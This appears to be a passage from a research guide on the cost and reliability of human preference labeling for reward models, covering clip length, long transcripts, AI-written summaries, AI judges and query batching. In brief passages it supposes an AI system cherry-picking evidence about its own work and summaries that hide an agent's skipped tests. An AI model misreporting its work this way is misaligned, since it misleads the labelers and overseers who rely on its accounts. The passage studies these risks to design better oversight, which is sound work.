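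In their model, viewers judge the rewards within the clip plus a rough guess about what comes next. Errors in that guess matter less in longer clips, because the model discounts later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, the guess has a weight of 79% after a 25-step clip, 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. But with a fixed amount of footage, longer clips mean fewer comparisons. In a small test, Assmus and colleagues found that clips could be too short or too long for the best results.

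It's also harder to tell from a long clip which moment decided the answer. The reward model learns only that one clip's total reward should be higher than the other's. If the agent shoots an enemy in one step out of 25, the model needs many other comparisons to credit that step. With 200 steps, there are eight times as many candidates. In simulated experiments with clips of 1 to 20 steps, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that longer clips clearly improved learning in one test, helped slightly in others and made no difference in another.

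The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting labelers adjust the clip length or having the agent adapt it. A button that extends both clips equally would be a simple way to try the first option, and logging its use would show which situations need more footage.

A pilot study can find a good starting length. Labelers could judge clips of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in random order, with "can't tell" as an option. The designer would look for the bend in the plot of time per query against clip length, then check how often labelers at that length choose "can't tell" and how often two of them agree. If many choose "can't tell", the clips are too short, even if labelers answer quickly.

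### Starting both clips from the same state

If two clips begin in different states, the labeler has to understand two situations. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), both clips started from the same state. The system ran two versions of the agent from that state for a fixed number of steps and asked which run was closer to the desired behavior. The clips lasted 10 or 20 steps in three tasks and 300 steps in a bicycle-balancing task, where the steps were so short that 300 of them covered only a few seconds of riding. An automated expert gave all the answers, so the experiments don't measure how much time a shared start saves people.

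To get an estimate from the time model, suppose a labeler needs 30 seconds to understand a scene in a simulated kitchen, 10 seconds to watch each clip and 5 seconds to make each comparison.

| Query | Different starting states (seconds) | Same starting state (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 85 | 55 |
| Best of four | 175 | 85 |

If clips start from different states, each has its own context, so showing more of them together saves no orientation time. If they start from the same state, that state is the context and the clips are responses to it, so the earlier rule for the number of responses applies. In this example, with a within-context correlation of 0.2, the rule gives *K* of about four. A shared start also reduces *a*, so the best clips are somewhat shorter.

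The simulator has to be able to start from a chosen state, which Assmus and colleagues note is impossible in some environments. Even where it is possible, some states are poor starting points. In the bicycle task, most starting positions led to a fall whatever the agent did, so the clips looked alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore started only from positions close to balance. In more complex environments, states picked at random may be ones the agent could never reach, as Christiano and colleagues point out. A practical solution is to save states the agent has visited and run several continuations from each.

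Comparisons are also fairer when the clips start from the same point. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people 20-step clips from expert runs of a robot arm opening a window, which involves grasping the handle and then pulling it. When asked which clip did more to achieve the goal, people clearly preferred those from later in the task. Such answers mostly teach the reward model that pulling comes after grasping, and teach it little about how to grasp well.

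Luan and colleagues illustrate the waste with a model task that has 100 stages and five possible actions in each. To act well, the agent only needs to know the best action in each stage. Ranking all 500 stage-action pairs together would take at least 3,767 error-free comparisons, while ranking the five actions separately in each stage takes 700. The example is favorable to separate ranking because the agent moves on to the next stage whatever it does. If an agent can choose which situations to get into, some comparisons between stages are necessary.

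When two clips can't start from the same state, the next best option is to choose clips from similar stages. Luan and colleagues estimate how easily the agent can get from one state to another, treat states that are easy to move between as the same stage, and favor pairs of clips from similar stages. This removes much of the unfairness, but the labeler still has to understand two scenes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used clips of three actions that shared a starting state in some experiments and had different ones in another.

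### When previews cost more than they save

Letting people watch a clip before they have to judge it can also help them get oriented. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart et al., 2026) tested this with 25 people who played a two-minute shooting game and then marked how their excitement had risen and fallen. Normally, people do this while watching a recording of the entire session. PREFAB predicts where excitement changed and shows only those parts. Its clips last at least 5 seconds because viewers need about 3 seconds to grasp a scene and react with a delay of 1 to 3 seconds.

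Each participant tried the full recording, clips alone, and clips with a preview, where they watched each clip once before marking it. Sixteen people liked the previews best, and two preferred clips alone. Clips with previews took less mental and physical effort than the full recording, and the previews made people more confident in their answers. Without previews, many participants found it stressful to react to such short clips, even though they had just played the game.

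The previews usually took more time than the clips saved. The clips covered an average of 68% of the session, and the previews doubled the viewing time to 136% of the session's length. Watching the clips twice is faster than watching the whole recording only when they cover less than half of it, which happened in 3 of the 50 sessions with clips. In a larger collection of recordings from nine games, it would have happened in 12% to 25% of sessions, depending on the game.

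Moon and colleagues suggest previewing only the shortest clips. On average, about seven of the eleven clips in a session were shorter than 6 seconds. Previewing those would add roughly 40 seconds to the 83 seconds of clips, making the total about as long as the full session. That would keep some of the benefit without the extra time, though nobody has tested whether people would find it as comfortable.

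Rating one's own excitement is a different task from comparing two agents, but the labeler's time can be counted the same way. A three-second lead-in before each of two clips adds 6 seconds if the labeler watches them in turn. The lead-ins save time only if they shorten orientation by more than 6 seconds in total, though they may still be worthwhile if they make the answers more reliable. If both clips start from the same state, one lead-in serves both and adds only 3 seconds.

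Some of the context is the same in every clip, and labelers can learn it once. Christiano and colleagues had contractors play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. If a labeler then answers 1,000 queries, those five minutes add an average of 0.3 seconds per query.

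## Documents and transcripts too long to read in full

Labelers can learn a game once, but they have to read each new novel, codebase or transcript of an agent that worked for hours, and this can take longer than the rest of the query. Once c reaches twenty minutes or twelve hours, reducing r and d hardly helps, so the designer has to shorten the reading or give it to someone else.

### Hours per judgment

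In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had industry professionals compare AI models' work with human experts' work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals read a request and up to 17 reference files, then the finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results use nine comparisons per task for each of seven models, or nearly 14,000 in all.

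Labelers for *ReportLogic* (2026) earned about $28 for comparing two long research reports, which would be the pay for 84 minutes of work at $20 an hour. Labelers for *Counsel* (2026) checked errors that AI judges had flagged in agent transcripts, which took about 20 minutes per transcript for customer-service tasks and 30 for data-analysis tasks.

How well people agree after this much reading depends on the question. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had labelers use written rules for each requirement to decide whether an agent operating a computer had completed its task. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked people where failed agent runs averaging 156 steps had gone wrong. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) had two people compare pairs of research reports in a small test.

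| Question | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the whole task? | 89% to 99% |
| Which professional's or model's work is better? | 71% |
| Which role in the agent system caused the failure? | 66% |
| Which research report is better, or is it a tie? | 13 of 20 pairs |
| Which step caused the failure? | 40% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a choice among 156 steps leaves far more room to disagree than a yes or no. But 38% of the pairs of step labels were more than 20 steps apart. A project will probably get more consistent answers by asking whether a run met a written requirement than by asking where it went wrong.

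Meta mostly avoided having people annotate long texts for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this was largely impractical because the reading was tedious and slow. Earlier versions of the model generated most of the long examples instead. Meta used only short contexts for preference training, and found that this didn't hurt performance on long ones as long as the model had already learned long-context tasks well.

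That result doesn't rule out a benefit from long-context preferences. It also doesn't help a project that needs judgments about the long material itself, such as which of two agents worked more carefully.

### Cutting the context

The simplest solution is to show less of the text. In their summarization tasks, Ziegler and colleagues cut each article or post at the last line break within its first 500 tokens, so that it ended with a whole sentence. Five hundred tokens is roughly 375 words, or 75 seconds of reading at the pilot's speed. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reports that the news articles in one of the datasets Ziegler and colleagues used average 804 words, so the cut saves more than half the reading time.

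The AI system saw the same shortened text as the labeler. If it had read the whole article, it could have mentioned something true from the second half, and the labeler would have marked it as invented. Training on such labels would teach the system to ignore the ends of documents.

Showing only the beginning of a document works for news, where the main facts usually come first, but works badly for a contract with an important exception on page 40. Showing only the end of an agent transcript includes the result but can omit the mistake that caused a failure. In the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the median run continued for 48 steps after the decisive error. A labeler who saw only the last 50 steps would miss that error in about half the runs, and one who saw the last 100 would miss it in more than a quarter.

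### Splitting the judgment into parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI models to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A program divided each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers compared summaries of one passage or one group at a time, with earlier summaries available as background.

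Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took 1.5 minutes. Labelers usually compared three summaries of each passage in pairs, which brought the time down to 1.8 minutes per pair. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours.

Splitting a book into parts saves labelers time only if they leave most of the parts unjudged. At 4 minutes each, one comparison for each of 200 passages would take more than 13 hours. Wu and colleagues found that training on only the first section of each book (its first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them) produced whole-book summaries about as good as those from training on every level. Labelers could therefore spend their time on the openings of many books.

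The method can hide errors because labelers judge each summary only against the text it was made from. If a passage summary is wrong, the mistake becomes part of the source for the next level, where labelers can't tell that it is a mistake. Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than summaries at any single level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model had only that passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler with the same passage could easily have accepted this.

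Some of what matters in a book doesn't appear in any one part. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through details too small for any chapter summary. Agent transcripts have a similar problem. In one run from Zhang and colleagues, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the totals for two nights. It later checked the budget repeatedly and even corrected a different mistake, but kept the wrong prices. A labeler who judged only those later steps would have thought the agent was working carefully.

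A designer can also split the response and leave the context whole. Krishna and colleagues had people check whether summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers were faithful to the source. Some labelers rated whole summaries, while others marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the researchers averaged the marks. With clause-level marking, the standard deviation between labelers on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers. Averaging many small judgments tends to cancel individual errors, so some of this drop would occur even if people judged no more carefully.

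The researchers then tested whether half the clauses would be enough. Scores from a random half ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as scores from all the clauses, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means an identical order). The standard deviation between labelers rose by 30 to 40%.

However, judging half the clauses takes more than half the time, because the labeler still has to learn the whole story. In a related experiment with the stories, labelers took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they were still learning the story at the start.

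Splitting also changes the question people answer. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), people checked 12 research reports against a total of 3,695 specific requirements. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement on overall preferences in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* was lower, with a kappa of 0.47. But meeting more requirements doesn't necessarily make a report better. In the first batch of topics in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), people strongly preferred the system that covered fewer of the required points. Its reports were easier to read on every topic, which may be part of the reason.

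A project that wants preferences should therefore also ask for an overall judgment. In one setup, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts judge the relevance, completeness and citations of three reports and then rank all three. Ranking the reports adds little time once an expert has read them.

### Summaries, highlights and quoted evidence

Highlighting the relevant passages might spare labelers from reading a whole document. Krishna and colleagues tested this with stories of about 5,200 words. They planted errors in half of a set of summary clauses and highlighted story sentences related to each clause. An algorithm chose the highlights in one condition, and the researchers chose them by hand in another.

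| Highlights | Accuracy | Median seconds per clause | Median seconds, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Chosen by an algorithm | 92% | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlights helped people get started but made little difference overall. A highlight can confirm a true statement by showing where it comes from, but a false statement may have no matching sentence to highlight, so the labeler has to search the rest of the story to make sure. Most of the labelers the researchers questioned considered it essential to read the whole document.

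These highlights saved little time but did little harm. An aid that offers conclusions is riskier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They had the agent's full record for every task. For half the tasks, they also had a list of requirements, each marked as met or unmet and linked to the relevant steps. The marks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark.

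Accuracy was 73% without the list and 77% with it, a difference of two answers out of 48. The average time fell from 233 seconds to 221. But when people accepted an incorrect answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the list, compared with 3.6 without it. A project that gives more weight to confident answers would therefore have given more weight to these mistakes.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested more directly whether an aid's errors pass into the labels. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant had researched each sentence, and the researchers varied how much of its work people saw. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its own verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

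| What labelers saw | Labeler accuracy when the AI was right | Labeler accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quotes helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but misled people when it was wrong. In a later round, after more practice, the same pool of labelers was more accurate without assistance, and quotes no longer improved their work. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help.

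Two other studies support showing evidence. In *HANSEL* (2026), people who checked a web agent's answers using extracted evidence were right 82% of the time, compared with 75% without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the evidence led people to accept more wrong answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that explanations built from relevant excerpts didn't make people rely too much on bad advice. It also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, and an AI system that selects quotes about its own work may have a reason to cherry-pick them.

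High agreement among labelers doesn't prove that an aid is safe. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding agents' transcripts, and two people then reviewed each complete transcript. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.94, but some of it may come from the AI draft they both started from. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) checked for this by measuring how often the final human labels matched each model's suggestions. This check is ambiguous, because labels also match when the model is right.

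A designer can plant errors to measure more clearly how often an error in the summary becomes an error in the label. For 5% of queries, the designer alters a fact in the summary that should change the preference, gives the altered summary to some labelers and the correct one to others, and compares the two groups' answers. The altered queries should stay out of the training data.

### Asking someone who already knows the context

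Some people need to read almost no extra context to compare two responses. A user who asked an AI system for help knows what they wanted, and a programmer who maintains a codebase already knows the code. AI developers can ask such people which response they prefer as they go about their normal work.

Knowing the context well may also improve agreement between labelers. To evaluate whole-book summaries, Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 new books. The labelers agreed on the relative quality of model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries of short Reddit posts. However, the book summaries came from models of very different quality, which makes agreement easier. Each book had 15 summaries from the larger models alone, so for a labeler who rated them all, the 12 hours of reading came to at most 48 minutes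 per summary.

Even experts need time to read the context. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study had experience in the relevant occupation, but they still took over an hour per comparison because they didn't know the particular files.

Users know their own request but may know very little about what an agent did to fulfill it. In an earlier study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people used a web-browsing agent, and many checked only its final answer. On one task about ticket prices, the agent most often failed by guessing the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was on an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

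The designer also loses control over the standard. Three participants noticed that an aquarium's prices varied by day. One wanted the average, another the maximum and the third the weekend price. On a different task, one of the three received five of the six relevant recipes and considered that good enough. These are legitimate preferences, and a system that serves those people should learn from them. But a reward model can't distinguish disagreement about quality from a difference in what users wanted unless the request includes that difference.

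Users choose what to ask about and whether to answer, so the data will overrepresent frequent users and popular tasks, and may contain almost nothing about rare failures. Measuring how often labelers agree is also hard, because a second labeler would have to learn the context from the beginning.

A sensible division of labor is to ask users whether the result met their needs and to pay trained labelers to check a random sample for errors the users couldn't see. Limiting each user's weight in training would keep the most active users from dominating.

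### Letting an AI judge read

An AI judge can read a book in minutes, but providers charge by the token. A longer context therefore costs more, much as it takes a human labeler more time to read.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries of a Reddit post would cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human labeler. Labels have become much cheaper since then. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labels for short TikTok comments cost about $0.001 each from GPT-5.2 and $0.083 each from people. Long material costs more. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a separate instance of Claude read each agent transcript in full, and the budget covered only 96 records.

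The choice between pairs and lists therefore comes up again. Suppose a document has 100,000 tokens, each of four responses has 500, and the provider charges $1 per million tokens read. Many providers can also store a processed prompt and charge less when a later call starts with the same text. We assume that rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Method | Calls | Cost without storage | Cost with the document stored |
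|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, each in both orders | 12 | $1.21 | $0.22 |
| One list of four, in one order | 1 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| One list of four, in four orders | 4 | $0.41 | $0.14 |

These prices are illustrative and leave out the judge's written reasoning, which usually costs more per token than the text it reads. The pairs cost three times as much as the four lists without storage, but only 1.6 times as much with it, because the provider then charges full price for the document only once. Similarly, a person who answers several queries about one document can rely on memory instead of rereading it all each time.

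The table includes several orders because AI judges can favor a response for its position, such as whichever comes first. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* offset this by asking about each pair twice with the order reversed, which doubled the number of calls. If the two answers conflict, the project can record a tie. A list of four has 24 possible orders, and running them all would cancel the savings. Four calls are enough to put each response in each position once, although they don't balance which responses appear next to each other.

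A project can also process each long document once and reuse the result. For *CompareDR* (2026), an AI system converted 360 research reports into structured graphs. The judge used these graphs for 6,984 ratings of single reports and 23,256 pairwise judgments, which covered every pair in both orders. An error in a graph would affect every judgment that used it, creating the same kind of within-context correlation as a labeler's misreading.

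AI judges do best on questions with objective answers. *MKA* (2026) used an AI judge to check professional work against specific requirements, such as whether a calculated value was correct. The judge agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.91, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.996. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader on the broader question of whose work was better, but they still recommend human experts. Their grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other.

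Finding the source of a failure in a long transcript is hard. Zhang and colleagues gave complete transcripts to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it identified the exact step where the failure originated 7.6% of the time. A method that first summarized segments and then retrieved the original text of suspicious steps raised this to 24.1%. Stronger models may do better, but an AI judge won't necessarily use all of a transcript well just because it fits in one prompt.

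Dividing the work between AI judges and people is often best. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 of 1,918 sentences (15%) to people. This gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. When people also saw the AI's quotes, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The method requires a judge whose confidence matches its accuracy, which a project should verify on its own material.

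### An example with a summary and spot checks

When people do need to judge long material, they can avoid most of the reading by using an AI-written summary and checking parts of the original. Many already work this way. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work rather than reviewing it in full.

Suppose an AI system has written two short reports on what an agent did, and a labeler must choose the more accurate one. The agent's transcript takes 1,200 seconds to read, each report takes 10 and the decision takes 10, for a total of 1,230 seconds. We can assume a labeler who reads everything is right 83% of the time, the figure estimated earlier for labelers comparing summaries.

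A second labeler reads a 300-word summary of the transcript in 60 seconds and may check three places in the original for a minute each. For 80% of queries, the summary contains what the labeler needs, and this labeler, too, is right 83% of the time. For the other 20%, the summary leaves out the deciding fact, such as that the agent never ran its tests. A labeler who doesn't discover the omission chooses the wrong report 83% of the time.

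Three minutes of random checks cover 15% of the transcript, so they have a 15% chance of finding a fact that appears in one place. Targeted checks go to the places where the two reports disagree, and we can suppose they find the fact 80% of the time.

| Method | Seconds | Right overall | Right when the summary hides the deciding fact | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 1,230 | 83% | 83% | 1.0 |
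| Summary only | 90 | 70% | 17% | 4.7 |
| Summary and random checks | 270 | 72% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Summary and targeted checks | 270 | 80% | 70% | 3.8 |

The summary alone has the highest information rate, but it is the most dangerous method. The rate in the last column is calculated as if mistakes were random and would average out over many labels, but mistakes caused by the summary are systematic. If the summarizer regularly fails to mention skipped tests, most labels will favor the report that hides them, and a larger dataset will make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. In this example, most of the labels on those queries will be right only if checks find the hidden fact more than half the time.

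Targeted checks are nearly four times as efficient as full reading here, but only if they find 80% of the hidden facts. To test this, the designer can have a second person read the whole transcript for one query in ten. That raises the average time per query from 270 seconds to 393, which is still less than a third of the time full reading takes.

Comparing the two people's choices is a slow way to detect a bad summary. Two full readers would agree 72% of the time, and a full reader and someone making random checks would agree 64%, so telling those rates apart would take hundreds of double readings. It is quicker to ask the full reader whether the summary left out or misstated anything that decided the choice, and whether the first labeler's checks found it.

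## Grouping and ordering queries that share a context

A labeler can answer several queries about a long post after one reading if they come close together. Many projects therefore handle queries in batches, but people use the word "batch" for three different practices:

- The labeler answers several questions after one reading, such as which of two summaries is more accurate and which is clearer.
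- The labeler answers related queries in sequence, such as one pair of summaries of a post and then another pair of summaries of the same post.
- The project sends out many queries together and updates its model only when all the answers are in.

The table uses the 570-word post, with c = 120 seconds, r = 30 and d = 10. It assumes that labelers who come back to a post later have to reread everything.

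| What goes together | Seconds if grouped | Seconds if spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions about one pair of responses | 220 | 760 |
| Two pairs of responses to one post | 260 | 380 |
| Two pairs on different posts, sent out before one model update | 380 | 380 |

Sending queries out together saves waiting time but no reading time.

### Fifty-two questions about one video

Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*, tested how many questions people can answer after watching a video once. Online workers watched roughly 30-second videos of household activities at double speed. They ticked what they saw on a list of up to 52 entries, such as someone using a laptop or a broom. Watching a video and answering Q questions took about 14.1 + 1.15Q seconds.

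In one experiment, workers answered 52 questions about each of 140 videos, either one question per viewing or all at once. Recall is the share they ticked of the activities known to be in the video, and precision is the share of their ticks that a later check confirmed.

| Questions per viewing | Minutes per video | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.61 | 56.3% | 81.0% |
| 52 | 1.10 | 45.0% | 86.4% |

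Asking all the questions at once took about an eighth of the time. Workers missed more activities but wrongly ticked fewer. Recall dropped sharply once the list had more than five to seven questions, which is about as many items as people can hold in short-term memory.

Workers with only one question weren't especially careful either. They spent about 10 seconds per viewing, but an average video lasts 15 seconds at double speed, so many must have answered before the end. People may put less effort into understanding a context when they have only one question about it.

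Because the long list is so quick, a project can give it to several workers and count an activity if anyone ticks it. Sigurdsson and colleagues compared this with improved versions of the short lists:

| Questions per viewing | Passes through all 52 questions | Minutes per video | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.2 | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 52 | 3 | 3.8 | 76.7% | 83.8% |
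| 52 | 5 | 6.3 | 85.3% | 81.2% |

If each pass had an independent 45% chance of catching an activity, five passes would have caught 95% of them (1 − 0.55^5). They caught 85%, so workers tended to miss the same activities. Even so, the long list was clearly the best use of time, and its advantage grew with video length. For videos of 40 to 60 seconds, 4.4 minutes of work gave 62.7% recall with the long list and 37.4% with five questions per viewing. For videos under 20 seconds, the number of questions made little difference.

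A labeler probably can't answer nearly as many preference questions per reading. A question about household activities takes about a second, and if one worker misses something, the next may catch it. A preference question may take 10 seconds, and a labeler who has stopped paying attention still has to choose a response. Four or five questions per reading is a cautious limit until a pilot supports more.

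Making minor questions optional also helps. When Sigurdsson and colleagues required a yes or no answer to every question on a long list, the time per video rose from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes and recall fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. A project could require an overall preference and offer optional tick boxes for specific faults, such as "contradicts the post".

When labelers answer many questions per reading, a project could fill in an AI judge's answers and have labelers correct them. Evidence on this is mixed. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), AI suggestions made 54 participants faster and more accurate. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. For preference data, it is safer to hide AI suggestions until the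 labeler has answered.

### Keeping related queries together

Related queries save reading time only if the labeler still remembers the context, so interruptions can reduce the saving. In *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), workers answered questions about an illustrated map. They were slower on the next task after a delay or a task about a different map, according to *How One Microtask Affects Another* (Newell and Ruths, 2016). The experiment didn't test whether their answers got worse.

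Changing the type of task also slows people down. *Scheduling Human Intelligence Tasks in Multi-Tenant Crowd-Powered Systems* (Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux, 2016) describes an experiment in which one group of 24 workers alternated between identifying butterflies and matching product names. Two other groups did 10 or 25 tasks of one type before switching. Workers were significantly faster in runs of 25 than when alternating. They were also faster in runs of 10, but this could have been chance (p = 0.09). A preference project may slow people down in the same way if it keeps switching between pairs, rankings and ratings.

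A sequence can keep the task the same or keep the text the same. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) compared the two in *Chain Reactions*, using sequences of three short writing tasks. Some people did the same task on three sentences, and others did three different tasks on one sentence. For simple tasks, repeating the task was faster. People found a repeated word in 14.9 seconds if they had just done that task on other sentences, and in 18.5 seconds if they had just done other tasks on the same sentence.

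When the tasks were harder, keeping the sentence the same made the last task, paraphrasing, feel less demanding (3.85 on average, compared with 4.95). It didn't improve people's work or make them faster, but the lack of a time saving isn't surprising, because a single sentence takes only seconds to reread. Comparing responses depends on meaning, as paraphrasing does, so grouping queries by context should suit it.

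Doing easier tasks first may help people start a harder one sooner, but little evidence suggests that it improves their work. In another experiment by Cai and colleagues, people started typing a paraphrase after 16 seconds if they had first done two moderately easy tasks on the same sentence, and after 47 seconds if they hadn't. The easier tasks didn't help them finish the paraphrase significantly faster or write a better one. *Task Sequence Design*, by Yin, Chen and Sun, also found similar quality whether a task followed an easier or a harder one.

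Labelers also interrupt themselves. In *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing*, workers switched to other tasks every five minutes on average, and more frequent switching appeared to make their work worse. At that rate, a labeler would leave a transcript that takes twenty minutes to read three or four times before answering a query. A project should put all of a labeler's queries about one context into a single assignment and log long breaks, since the labeler may have to reread after one.

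### Conversations

In a conversation, each turn adds a little context to what the labeler has already read. Suppose each turn has a 30-word message from the user, the labeler compares two 100-word responses to it, and the conversation continues with one of them.

A labeler who follows the conversation from the start reads only the new message (6 seconds) and the two responses (60 seconds), then decides (10 seconds), for a total of 76 seconds per turn. A labeler who joins at turn t must first read t messages and t − 1 earlier responses, which takes 26t − 20 seconds at the pilot's speed for context.

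| Turns | Seconds with one labeler throughout | Seconds with a new labeler at each turn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 380 | 640 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 760 | 1,930 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1,520 | 6,460 | 4.3 |

Skipping some turns may still be better. If the labeler reads all ten turns but compares responses at only four of them, the conversation takes 460 seconds. Comparing responses at the other six would add 50 seconds each, while comparing responses to the first message of a new conversation takes 76. The extra comparisons are worthwhile if each is at least two thirds as useful for training as one from a new conversation.

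Labelers should see the turns in order, with later ones hidden, because in a recorded conversation the user's next message can reveal which response the user received and whether it helped. If the conversation is live and continues with the response the labeler prefers, a poor choice at turn 2 becomes part of the context for every later turn, and the labeler may be reluctant to admit the mistake. Continuing with a randomly chosen response prevents the labeler's choices from determining the later context, but some conversations will then continue from the worse response.

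### Sending out queries before the model is updated

In active learning, the model's current uncertainty determines which query comes next. Ideally, the model would update after every answer, but then the labeler has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured this delay in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, using five simulated tasks such as driving a car and tossing a ball. Choosing queries one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per query, while choosing ten at once took about 4 to 6.

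The disadvantage of choosing queries in batches of ten is that the answer to the first can't influence the choice of the other nine. The queries are also likely to overlap, because when the model's uncertainty is high for one comparison, it is usually high for similar ones. Taking the ten most uncertain queries can therefore mean asking nearly the same question ten times.

Bıyık and Sadigh's best method, successive elimination, starts with the 200 most informative queries. It finds the two most alike, removes the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. In a simple test system with noisy answers, the algorithm learned the most from a given number of answers when it chose one query at a time. Successive elimination came next. Taking the ten most informative queries was the worst of the batch methods, though still better than choosing at random.

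The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for batches than for one-at-a-time selection. With a batch size of ten, it allows for ten times as many queries, because the proof pessimistically assumes that only one query in each batch is informative. In practice, one-at-a-time selection did poorly on two of the five tasks, perhaps because its search for the best query got stuck. The time comparison also somewhat favors batches, since only the batch methods chose from queries sampled in advance.

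Batching helps more when contexts are short. For example, a labeler might wait 120 seconds per query when the system selects queries one at a time, and 5 seconds when it selects them in batches.

| Query | Seconds, one at a time | Seconds, in batches | Extra queries at which batches stop saving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of flea summaries | 210 | 95 | 121% |
| Pair based on a twenty-minute transcript | 1,350 | 1,235 | 9% |

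With the transcript, a two-minute wait hardly matters, but a redundant query wastes twenty minutes. The system can also use the answers so far to choose the next query while the labeler is still reading, which avoids much of the wait.

Retraining a large reward model after every answer usually takes too long, so most projects need to send queries in batches. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size, because early answers are the most informative. If several queries in a batch share a context, the same labeler should answer them one after another.

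### How grouping affects the answers

Earlier questions can change how people answer later ones. Newell and Ruths had people describe ten images in their own words. The first five images differed between groups; for example, one group saw food and another saw other objects. The last five were the same for everyone.

On the first shared image, at least 28.1% of one group's distribution of answers didn't overlap with the other's, and on the fifth, at least 12.4% still didn't. People who had seen food didn't always mention it more often, but they used more specific words, such as "apple" and "cheese", and used the word "food" less.

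A choice between two summaries is probably harder to influence than a free description, so these percentages may not apply to preference queries. But a similar shift in attention seems likely. A labeler who has just noticed that flea summary A is wrong about Comfortis will probably check summaries C and D for the same error, and may not notice that both leave out San Diego. Questions about a single pair can also shift attention. Labelers who judge accuracy first may give it more weight in their overall preference, so the overall question should come first if that is the answer used for training.

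Grouping also repeats misreadings, because a labeler who misreads a post may get every comparison on it wrong. Suppose labelers misread one post in ten, and a project collects six comparisons on each of 100 posts. Misreadings affect about 60 of the 600 comparisons whether each post has one labeler or six. With one labeler per post, they affect all six comparisons on about ten posts, whereas with six independent labelers, they would affect most of the comparisons on only about one post in 800. A confusing post may mislead several labelers in the same way, though, so the real figure would be higher.

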